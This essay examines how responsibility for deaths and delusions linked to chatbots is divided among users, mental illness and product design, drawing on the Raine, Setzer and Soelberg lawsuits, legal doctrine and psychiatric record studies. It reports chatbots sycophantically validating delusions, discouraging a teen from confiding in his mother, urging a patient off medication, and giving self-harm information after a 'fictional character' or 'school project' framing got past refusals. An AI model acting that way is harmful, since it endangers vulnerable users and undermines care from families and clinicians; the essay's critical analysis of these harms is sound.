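# How blame for chatbot harms is divided between users, products and mental illness

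## The cases and the three explanations offered for them

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT every week for schoolwork, office work, companionship or advice. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot makers after relatives died following long conversations with these products. People offer three main explanations for such deaths: the user's choices, the user's mental illness, and the way the company built the product. Which explanation prevails affects who pays damages and whether the products change.

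Lawsuits against OpenAI are multiplying. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists thirteen complaints against the company from two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The complaints range from suicide and delusions to the collection of children's data and poor tax advice.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in southern California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), a New York Times report, his family described a difficult period in which a bowel condition had flared up and he had switched to online school, staying up late and spending more time alone. They also said he went to the gym with his brother almost every night, his grades were improving and he was looking forward to returning to his classes.

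Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024, was writing to it about emptiness and anxiety by late autumn, and by March was spending nearly four hours a day on it. From January he asked about ways to end his life, and ChatGPT supplied information. It also urged him many times to tell someone or contact a helpline. The Raines allege that he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April, that he told ChatGPT about the attempts, and that some of its replies discouraged him from confiding in his mother. His parents learned of these conversations only after his death, when his father opened the app on Adam's phone.

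The public has seen parts of the transcripts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the family's lawyers had quoted the chats selectively, and said the company had given the court the full transcripts under seal. Three counts from the logs measure different things, so all could be accurate. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). A Washington Post analysis of his account data, relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, found 74 warnings against suicide. The Raines' lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

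One exchange from March can support all three explanations. According to the Raines, Adam asked ChatGPT about a method, and it at first withheld the information and gave him crisis resources. After he replied that he was building a character, ChatGPT gave him the information.

Someone who attributes the death to Adam's choices sees a user who had help available and got round a safeguard with a false statement. OpenAI argues partly along these lines, and PC Gamer quotes its claim that his "misuse" caused or contributed to the harm. Someone who attributes the death to illness asks why he wanted the information. The day before he died, he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11 and that something was chemically wrong with his brain, so the thoughts were years older than his use of ChatGPT. Someone who attributes the death to design points out that ChatGPT suggested the excuse itself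 when it offered to help if he was asking for "writing or world-building", and that it accepted the story despite months of messages that contradicted it. The Raines' lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

Each of these explanations has some merit, but none is complete. The chatbot's part in suggesting the excuse weakens the argument from choice, as does Adam's age. Timing complicates the argument from illness, because the attempts his parents describe all fall in the last three weeks of his life, after months of these conversations. But those months also brought illness, medication and isolation, so the timing alone proves little. On design, Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, admitted to staff that in some of the replies from Adam's last days "our safeguards did not work as intended". Whether better safeguards would have saved him remains an open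 question. Jonathan Singer, an expert in suicide prevention, told The New York Times that "it's rarely one thing" that leads people to end their lives.

The two sides also begin the story at different points. Matthew Raine's testimony to Congress started with ChatGPT as "a homework helper" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit goes back to the years before Adam first used ChatGPT. These choices are examples of framing, which means putting forward some causes and actors in a story and leaving out others.

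### Sewell Setzer and Stein-Erik Soelberg

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been using Character.AI, a service on which people talk with role-playing chatbots. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes his relationship with the chatbot as intense and emotionally dependent, and reports that he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. His mother sued the company that year, alleging that the chatbot brought about his death, which the company denied in court (Tuquero, 2025). In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, without deciding whether the allegation was true. Misuse is harder to argue here than in Adam Raine's case, because a user who grows attached to a companion character is using the product much as its makers would expect.

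Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, a former technology worker, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police and the state medical examiner found that in August 2025 he killed her and then himself (Carrier Management, 2025). He had posted hours of video in which he scrolled through some of his exchanges with ChatGPT. CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* describes replies telling him that he was not mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had a divine purpose.

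The link between those replies and the killing is an allegation. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* reports that First County Bank, as Adams's executor, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. The bank's lawyers allege that ChatGPT confirmed her son's belief that she was spying on him and never suggested that he see a mental health professional. The chats he made public contain no discussion of killing her or himself. The lawyers say OpenAI has declined to give the estate the full chat history, so the most important evidence may be in records outsiders have not seen. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* announced a second suit over the same deaths, in federal court. The bank's case and the Raines' case both appear in a California court's order on coordinating such claims,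 *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Much of the bank's argument rests on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. Raine and Soelberg both used GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI replaced in August 2025 with one it had designed partly to flatter less. Cases like Soelberg's have also popularised the phrase "AI psychosis", which refers to delusions or related symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and people disagree about whether it is a good label.

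Suzanne Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate's claim cannot fail on the ground that she misused it. She also had no part in her son's choices or his illness, however much either explains her death.

### Cause, blame and liability

People arguing about these cases often mix up causal responsibility, blame and liability. Causal responsibility is how much someone or something contributed to an outcome, whether or not they were at fault. Blame is the moral judgement that a person or organisation did wrong and should answer for the result. Liability is a court's finding that a party must answer for a harm, usually by paying damages.

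Suppose almond meal gets into a bag of plain flour at a mill. A host bakes a cake with the flour, and a guest with a severe nut allergy eats a slice and ends up in hospital. If the almond, the baking or the allergy had been absent, the guest would have gone home well. Lawyers call each of these a "but-for" cause, meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. It makes no sense to ask what percentage of the harm the allergy caused, because all three were necessary, and the guest's allergy doesn't make the almond any less so.

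Blame is divided differently. The host helped cause the harm but did nothing wrong, and the guest is not to blame for being allergic. The mill deserves blame if it skipped its cleaning, but may deserve none if it cleaned with every care. Even then, courts in most American states could make it pay, because strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the maker was careless. A second guest who had read about the contaminated flour and did not bother to mention it would deserve some blame but would probably owe nothing in law.

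The Raines are suing for both negligence and strict liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), their strict liability claim argues that ChatGPT was a defective product because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They could in principle win that claim without proving that anyone at OpenAI behaved badly, though their lawyers allege that too.

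The but-for test is easier to apply to the flour example than to a suicide. Doctors know what almonds do to a person with a nut allergy, but nobody can repeat Adam Raine's last winter without ChatGPT to see whether he would have lived. In the newspaper's paraphrase, his parents believe that he would be alive, though still "full of angst and in need of help". Its reporter judged that no one can know for certain. His earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle the question, since many people have such thoughts for years and never act on them.

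People without legal training also separate cause from blame. Carro and Lagnado had about fifty volunteers read a story in which a user orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system does so. The volunteers then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the theft and how much each was to blame. The user averaged 82 for cause and 87 for blame, while the AI averaged 62 for cause and 47 for blame. The causal scores add up to far more than 100, so the volunteers were not dividing a fixed total, and they rated the AI considerably lower on blame than on cause. Because a bank theft is very different from a suicide, the exact scores should not be applied to suicide cases.

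### Who else might answer for the harm

Blame can also be directed at the people around the user. OpenAI's lawyers point towards those around Adam when they cite messages in which he told ChatGPT that others had ignored his cries for help. His mother, a social worker and therapist, answers that she never received an alert that her son's life was in danger. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after he died.

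The question of blame also extends to health and emergency services. Police had arrested Soelberg more than once before the killing, most recently that February, and it is fair to ask whether any of those arrests led to an offer of care. Carro and Lagnado mention the government's role in protecting minors, and regulators had left much undecided. When the Raines sued, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said the law had not yet settled how far internet services are liable for contributing to self-harm.

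Blame can also fall on the chatbot itself. Maria Raine reacted to the transcripts by saying "ChatGPT killed my son." She may be right about the cause, but a chatbot has no standing in court and no money to pay damages, so the lawsuits are against the companies and people behind it, including unnamed employees and investors.

### Where the explanations part

Defenders of the three explanations agree on more of the facts than their arguments suggest, but they disagree about whether a user's prior illness makes other causes unimportant. Those who put illness first hold that the chatbot added little to what was already going to happen. Their opponents reply that a user's vulnerability, meaning a higher risk of harm than most people face because of illness, age, isolation or crisis, may be necessary for the harm without being enough to cause it. Lawyers for Adams's estate go further and base their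 case on the illness, alleging that Soelberg was already unstable when he met GPT-4o "at the most dangerous possible moment". The same illness can therefore be used to argue that a company is less responsible or more responsible. Which argument is stronger depends partly on evidence about how heavy chatbot use affects people who are already unwell.

People also dispute who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it. Adam's parents noticed that he was more serious than usual, while OpenAI's computers held the text of his chats. The Raines' lawyers allege that flags for self-harm rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April. They also allege that the software gave his last photograph a risk score of zero, which makes it hard to treat everything in the logs as something the company knew. The company's help page listed four reasons a person might look at a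 conversation, and a user's distress was not among them. Some experts want human moderators to review such chats, which would reduce users' privacy. Adam understood what he was planning, but people dispute how freely a 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis chooses.

Each explanation also suggests a different remedy. If the user's choices explain the harm, clear warnings and terms of use may be enough. If illness explains it, the remedy is treatment, and perhaps keeping some people away from the product. If design explains it, the company should change the product or pay for the damage, though it may be unclear what to change. The Raines want ChatGPT to shut down conversations about suicide automatically, according to The Decoder. An earlier version did something similar, giving a crisis hotline and otherwise refusing to engage. A member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that the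 company moved away from this after experts advised that continued dialogue might support people better, and after users complained that being cut off was jarring.

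## The view that the user is responsible

Like the users who complained about being cut off, people who hold users responsible for chatbot harms want users to decide for themselves what they can talk about. They argue that adults choose what to ask a chatbot and whether to believe the answer, and that a company cannot police those choices without restricting everyone else.

### Treating adults as adults

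The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, took up the argument after adults sued OpenAI over delusions and emotional trauma. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* describes a chatbot as an expressive tool, like the printing press or the telegraph. The user decides what to ask, which replies to keep and how to use them. FIRE argues that if the lawsuits succeed, developers will have to remove anything that might set off their most vulnerable users, and will treat capable adults "as if they are on suicide watch".

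FIRE also makes a legal argument that a chatbot's replies are speech, and that American courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of their words on a willing audience, even when harm seemed foreseeable. It cites rap lyrics and television reports of violence as examples. FIRE accepts that words can hurt adults, whom it calls "neither impervious to nor helpless before AI's influence", but denies that courts should award damages for chatbots' effects on people.

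The federal judge who let the Setzer case proceed rejected Character.AI's claim that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Her ruling came early in the case, and other courts may disagree. FIRE's examples, such as rap songs, are also imperfect comparisons, because a song is the same for every listener, while ChatGPT writes each reply for one person. FIRE could answer that private conversation is speech too.

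In Techdirt's *Human Problems*, four legal academics make a related argument about general-purpose tools. They point out that suicide has no single cause, and they think the link between a chatbot company's conduct and a death is usually too weak for the law to count. On this view, a company that sells one tool for homework, tax questions and short stories cannot guarantee every use of it. A reader commenting under the article asked whether a knife maker should answer for a stabbing. Another replied that a knife's danger is obvious and that makers sell knives to adults, for cutting. The comparison helps the companies in one way, since being sharp doesn't make a knife defective. But a knife doesn't talk to its user, and the dispute in these cases is about what ChatGPT wrote.

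Defenders of this view also cite the loss of privacy. Three weeks after the Raines sued, Altman argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He also wanted adults to have wide freedom. He wrote that ChatGPT should not give suicide instructions by default but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. At the time, OpenAI did not report users at risk of suicide to the police, citing privacy in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). To find the few people in danger, software has to scan everyone's messages, and someone who expects a visit from the police may stop confiding in the chatbot. Altman also acknowledged that tighter rules had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model"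 plans amid erotica backlash*. The loss to those users was real, although he also had a commercial reason to care about it.

FIRE and Altman limit the argument to adults. FIRE objects to extending child-safety laws to adults, and Altman put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers because "minors need significant protection". The argument therefore doesn't apply to Adam Raine or Sewell Setzer, who were both minors. It fits best where an adult used a chatbot and was the only person harmed.

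### What OpenAI told the court

OpenAI relied on user responsibility when it answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. In the filing, which *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* describes in detail, the company denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It also argued that, if anything could be called a cause, the harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

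The company's lawyers cited its rules that users under 18 need the consent of a parent or guardian, that nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and that nobody may bypass its safety measures. They also cited a clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". They blamed Adam's failure to heed warnings or get help, and other people's failure to respond to "his obvious signs of distress". They said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. They also invoked Section 230, a federal law that has largely shielded online platforms from lawsuits over the content they carry. Whether it covers a chatbot's own replies is unsettled.

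According to Insurance Journal (2025), the filing also cited messages in which Adam told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help, and that he had had suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he first used it. OpenAI presented these messages alongside its count of more than 100 referrals to help.

On the same day, OpenAI published a statement on how it handles lawsuits about mental health, promising to start with the facts, argue its case respectfully, take care with private information and keep improving its technology whatever happens in court. OpenAI warned that its response to the lawsuit included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", but the statement did not mention misuse or the terms of use. In December the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts under seal. In *An update on our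 mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI repeated these principles and asked the public to "reserve judgment", since first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The request is fair, but OpenAI's own filing may also leave out relevant circumstances.

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

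### Rule-breaking, warnings and prior risk

In its answer, OpenAI argues that Adam broke the rules, that he was warned, and that he was already at risk. These three arguments are easy to confuse, but each would prove something different if it were true.

If Adam broke OpenAI's rules for using ChatGPT, he may deserve some blame for deceiving it, but that would not show that ChatGPT was harmless. Saying that his misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death implies that ChatGPT played a part in it. OpenAI's lawyers deny that ChatGPT caused his death, and they avoid contradicting themselves by arguing misuse only as a fallback in case that denial fails.

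The warnings would show that OpenAI took a precaution and that Adam knew where to find help. They count against any claim that ChatGPT simply ignored his distress. But they do not change what ChatGPT said in its other replies, which the Raines' complaint is mostly about. The figure of 100 can also weaken OpenAI's defense, because each time ChatGPT sent Adam to a crisis line, it was responding to signs of danger in his messages. A higher count makes it harder to argue that nothing in the chats indicated a risk.

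Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would show that his suffering did not begin with ChatGPT, and they make it more plausible that he might have died even if he had never used it. How much weight they deserve depends partly on clinical evidence about prior illness. But they are weak evidence that he was responsible. The more OpenAI stresses how ill he was, the less convincingly it can describe him as freely choosing to break a contract.

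### Whether the terms of use count

Few people read terms of use, and Adam was 16. California law generally lets people under 18 cancel their contracts. The rule requiring a parent's consent does little unless someone checks ages, and in September 2025 OpenAI was still building a system to estimate them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbids using its services for "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation", but that version took effect on 29 October 2025, more than six months after Adam died. A court would need to look at the terms that applied while he was alive.

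Another problem is that a ban on using ChatGPT for suicide is aimed at people in a suicidal crisis, who may be less able than anyone to follow it. OpenAI seems to have understood this. In August 2025 it said that reviewers could ban users who planned to harm others, while ChatGPT would offer sympathy and a helpline to users who wanted to harm themselves. It is odd for a company that treated suicidal users as people in need of help to accuse one of them of breaching its terms.

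Defenders of OpenAI can reply that Adam's moral responsibility never depended on a contract, because he didn't need to read the terms to know that ChatGPT was withholding something and that his story about a character was untrue. They can add that people in crisis still make choices, and that treating everyone with a mental illness as incapable of choosing would be insulting and would probably lead to more surveillance of them. Both points give good reason to think Adam had some control over what he did, but they don't show that he had enough to relieve OpenAI of blame. The terms of use add very little to either point.

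### Whether the use was unforeseeable

OpenAI's filing describes Adam's use as unforeseeable, which may be its least convincing claim. In autumn 2025 the company reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public calculated in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that, with 900 million users, this is about 1.35 million people a week.

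The figure is limited evidence because OpenAI published it after Adam's death, and it counts people who talk about suicide, most of whom may never try to bypass a safeguard. Older evidence is stronger. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, which it would have had no reason to do unless it expected people to ask for them. A rule against bypassing safeguards also implies that the company expected some users to try.

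ChatGPT's safeguards were not difficult to bypass. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked it about drugs, dieting and self-harm. It usually warned them first, then gave detailed answers once they said the request was for a presentation or a school project, according to Fortune (2025). The group published its results in August 2025, too late to have alerted OpenAI before Adam died. But if testers could get answers by mentioning a school project, saying the request was for a story about a fictional character was not an unusual way around the safeguards.

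This matters in court because the misuse defence is hard to prove in California. In a strict liability case, the family must first produce evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, as Justia's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* explains. The company then has to prove misuse. Under the standard jury instruction, reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the misuse must be "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it therefore counts as the sole cause of the harm. On the public evidence, OpenAI would struggle to meet that test. It could still ask a jury to reduce the damages under comparative fault, a separate rule that divides them according to each party's share of the fault.

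OpenAI's better reply is that expecting some users to be in danger is different from knowing which ones. A carmaker knows that people will die in its cars without knowing who. OpenAI has argued similarly in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists several central open questions, including whether chatbot providers have a duty to identify likely misuse. OpenAI's reply is weaker in Adam's case, because his parents say he told ChatGPT about his suicide attempts directly. By May 2026 the company was announcing updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up over time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*,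 2026). The updates suggest that such detection is possible, but they don't show that OpenAI could have done it a year earlier.

### Whether the choices were independent

The argument from choice depends on the user's decisions being his own. That is harder to accept in Adam's case, because ChatGPT had suggested the excuse he gave. It also presented itself as closer to him than his family was. Tuquero quotes court records in which ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

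The Raines' lawyers also allege that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o in its internal rules to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. If so, ChatGPT was following its rules when it accepted Adam's story, and "bypass" is a misleading word for what he did. Conversation length may have played a part too. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Someone who had relied on the chatbot for months could not have known that it might be less safe than when he started.

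People who stress responsibility reply that friends, novels and advertisements all influence people, yet nobody concludes that an influenced choice isn't a choice. They add that an instruction to assume good faith also serves novelists and researchers, and that a person who exploits it with a false story is still responsible for the deception. This reply works well against the idea that ChatGPT controlled Adam, but less well as a defence of OpenAI, because people do blame a friend who encourages someone's despair, even when that person made the final decision. The more the product shaped a choice, the less that choice can excuse the product's maker from blame. Lawyers deal with a similar problem when they consider superseding cause, a later act that cuts off an earlier party's liability.

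### The argument from parental duty

When the user is a child, some people hold the parents responsible. Parents have authority over their children and live with them, and they can notice changes in sleep, mood or friendships that software cannot detect. They can also take a device away. OpenAI requires parental consent, which assumes that someone at home is supervising. Its complaint that other people failed to respond also fits this view, although the quoted passages do not single out Adam's parents.

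Parental duty is a reasonable principle, but it depends on what parents can know and do. Adam's parents had no parental controls or alerts to help them. In the Setzer case, Rinkerman recounts from the court's opinion that the parents confiscated their son's phone, but he found a way around it.

OpenAI's phrase "obvious signs of distress" weakens its own defence. If the signs were obvious to people who had only Adam's mood and behaviour to go on, they should have been at least as obvious to a company whose systems were processing his explicit statements about suicide. OpenAI could fairly reply that a mother can look at her son and ask him what is wrong, while software has only text that may be fiction. That is a reason to expect a lot of parents once they have been told about the danger. Altman accepted that somebody has to tell them when he set out a plan in September 2025 for OpenAI to try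 to contact the parents of a suicidal teenager.

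## The view that illness is the main cause

In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI cited Adam's history of suicidal thoughts as well as his choices. Some commentators think such a history matters far more than anything else, because people who become delusional or suicidal during heavy chatbot use are usually ill already and, in their view, the illness would have harmed them even without a chatbot. This explanation places less blame on users than the argument from choice does, since nobody chooses to be ill. It also draws attention away from the company, because the obvious remedy is better treatment.

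### Old illness, new technology

In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality through hallucinations or through delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. People draw the content of their delusions from the world around them. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) traces this pattern back more than a century and mentions recent patients who believed that websites, satellites or messaging apps were manipulating them.

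In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the Swedish psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) compare chatbots to radio and television, which earlier patients thought were sending them personal messages. They call AI psychosis "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". Few people would say that a broadcaster caused schizophrenia in a listener who heard secret messages in the news, and it is fair to ask why a chatbot should be different.

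This history is good evidence that a technology can supply the theme of a delusion without causing the illness. It is much weaker evidence that a technology cannot make an illness worse, and Carlbring and Andersson don't use it that way. They write that "books and films do not converse" and think this difference may change the risk. A therapist supports a patient without agreeing with the delusion, but chatbots often go along with it. Halassa's *AI Psychosis?* makes a similar comparison with diaries and online forums. A diary only records a strange idea, and people on a forum sometimes push back, but a chatbot can develop almost any line of thought and find new connections for it.

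The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America* applies the argument to relapse. Its main example is a California lawyer with a history of temporary psychosis, who deteriorated after very long sessions with ChatGPT. His wife recognised the signs because she had seen them before. The columnist concludes that the episode was the latest stage of a long illness, and that people in psychosis have always seized on whatever was available, such as conspiracy tracts or cult documents. He accepts that chatbots can magnify existing troubles, but calls them "accelerants, not instigators".

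The wife's account is good evidence that the lawyer was ill before he used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that he would have relapsed at that time, or as badly, without ChatGPT. Some people with a history of psychosis stay well for years, and whatever ends such a period matters a great deal to them. By using the word "accelerant", the columnist also concedes more than they seem to intend, because an accelerant can make a controllable fire destructive even if it didn't start it.

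### Suicide and its earlier signs

The argument about suicide starts from its many causes, some of which appear long before a person uses a chatbot. In *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, Jess Miers (2026) writes that users in the current lawsuits showed warning signs before they used one, and that Adam Raine reportedly sought help first. She complains that journalists concentrate on the chats and neglect why people missed the earlier signs. Her complaint is reasonable, because knowing why they were missed could save lives whatever happens to chatbots.

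Her description of the lawsuits is too general, though. Fortune (2025) reported on seven suits from November 2025 alleging that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. Prior illness is therefore in dispute in some of these cases, although the allegations may be wrong, since people often hide their distress from their families.

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* adds that experts are bad at predicting suicide. It cites a literature review that found about half of people who died by suicide had denied any suicidal intent in the week or month before. The article argues that if psychiatrists cannot predict what will happen to patients they treat in person, lawyers and pundits should not be confident that a chatbot was the decisive factor in a death.

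Someone who doesn't know whether Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT also doesn't know that he would have died anyway. The research on denial also fits his case poorly. Psychiatrists struggle to foresee suicides partly because patients hide their plans from them, but the Raines allege that their son described his attempts to ChatGPT. A reader also pointed out under the article that a psychiatrist who fails to foresee a suicide differs from one who encourages it.

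### Two searches of patients' records

Newspapers and lawsuits focus on the most dramatic cases, so two research groups have searched psychiatric records for less dramatic ones. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the earlier search. A team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at the university, screened records from September 2022 to June 2025 for nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark, looking for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT".

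The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The team also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

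The team searched only psychiatric patients' records, so the study can't show how often chatbots harm people who are well. It also can't show the rate of harm among patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard thinks the 38 cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", though he attributes part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots to growing awareness among staff.

The Danish researchers say they have not shown that chatbots caused the harm. Østergaard still considers chatbots risky for anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He thinks illness largely determines who is in danger, but he does not excuse the product. He wants governments to regulate chatbots rather than let companies decide for themselves whether their products are safe.

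The second search, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gives more detail about the patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, started with the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care and searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 patients.

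Of these patients, 17 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking for recipes. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use. The remaining 28 had used a chatbot in a way that appeared to make their psychosis worse, and the researchers labelled this group "AI psychosis". They made up about one in 7,700 of the patients in mental health care.

Most of these 28 people had a history of psychiatric treatment, with 25 having taken medication, 24 having had outpatient care and 16 having stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Yet 17 of them (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. At least 14 of those 17 had a history of medication, since only three of the 28 had none. This is possible because doctors also prescribe psychiatric drugs for other conditions, such as depression and anxiety. A history of treatment is not quite the same as an earlier diagnosis, however,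 and some of the medication may have been for the episode itself.

If the histories are accurate, few of these patients were mentally well before they used a chatbot, as the illness view predicts. But psychosis was new for most of them, unlike the lawyer in The American Spectator, whose wife had seen the same thing before. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. Alternatively, doctors may ask patients in a first episode more questions about recent changes in their lives, and so hear about chatbots more often.

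The Vanderbilt researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played for each patient:

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | It worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 (64%) |
| Object | It became the subject of the delusion | 6 (21%) |
| Catalyst | It brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 (11%) |
| None of these | | 1 (4%) |

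The three catalyst cases are probably the best clinical evidence for treating illness as the main cause. The researchers judged that the chatbot seldom made a healthy person psychotic. But they classed it as an amplifier for nearly two thirds of the patients, and an amplifier still contributes to the harm. They also included patients in the AI psychosis group only if the notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis, so the study can describe such patients but cannot test whether the chatbot made them worse.

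Medical records are also limited to what patients chose to mention and clinicians chose to write down, and the Vanderbilt researchers did not have the chats. The count excludes people who never sought care or were never diagnosed with psychosis. Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That fits the suspicion that GPT-4o was unusually harmful, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing over the same period.

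The records also cannot establish whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first. A person entering a manic episode may sleep little and have grand ideas at three in the morning, when ChatGPT is easier to reach than a friend, so heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom. Tong and colleagues list four kinds of case that existing reports cannot reliably tell apart: a psychotic illness that takes its theme from AI, psychosis that AI-related stress sets off in a vulnerable person, a strongly held belief that is reinforced by a chatbot but falls short of full psychosis, and a mood disorder with delusions about AI. The view that illness is the main cause fits the first and last much better than the other two. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do.

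### How illness and a chatbot might act together

A psychiatric illness and a chatbot could each make the other more dangerous. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a cycle that often begins with ordinary use for work, study or entertainment. The user comes to trust the chatbot and moves on to personal or philosophical subjects, particularly if he is lonely or under stress. Because he expects no judgement, he shares ideas he might keep from other people. The fluent, personal replies make it easy to treat the chatbot as someone who understands.

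Chatbots then make the ideas harder to give up. They tend to agree with the user, a habit known as sycophancy that researchers have tested directly, and to invent plausible facts that he can take as evidence. He becomes more certain and more preoccupied, and may sleep less and withdraw from people who would have disagreed with him. That leaves him more dependent on the chatbot, which reinforces the ideas further.

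In this account, vulnerability affects both how a person uses a chatbot and how they react to it. Olisaeloka and colleagues also find it equally plausible that illness comes first and drives the heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. They present the mechanism as provisional and collected no new data to test it. Even so, their account shows that the claim that the illness would have run its course anyway needs more support. Its defenders would have to show that months of agreement from a chatbot make no difference to a delusion, whereas therapists avoid agreeing with delusions because they assume it does.

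Some case reports suggest that chatbots can also interfere with treatment. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), a review of 35 publications, includes the case of a 19-year-old man in a first episode of psychosis who confided in a chatbot called Noah for several hours a day. The chatbot supported his fear of medication and encouraged him not to take it, so his illness appeared to resist treatment. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about psychosis, worked on his chatbot use and helped him rebuild contact with other people. He received all of this help together, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. Even if illness is the main cause of harm in such cases, a chatbot that discourages treatment is probably part of the explanation.

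*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* similarly describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected another patient's behaviour, mental state and engagement with treatment, rather than as the primary cause of the psychosis.

### People with no known history

Reports of people who had never been mentally ill most directly challenge the illness view. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and, within three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He developed paranoia and stopped sleeping and eating properly.

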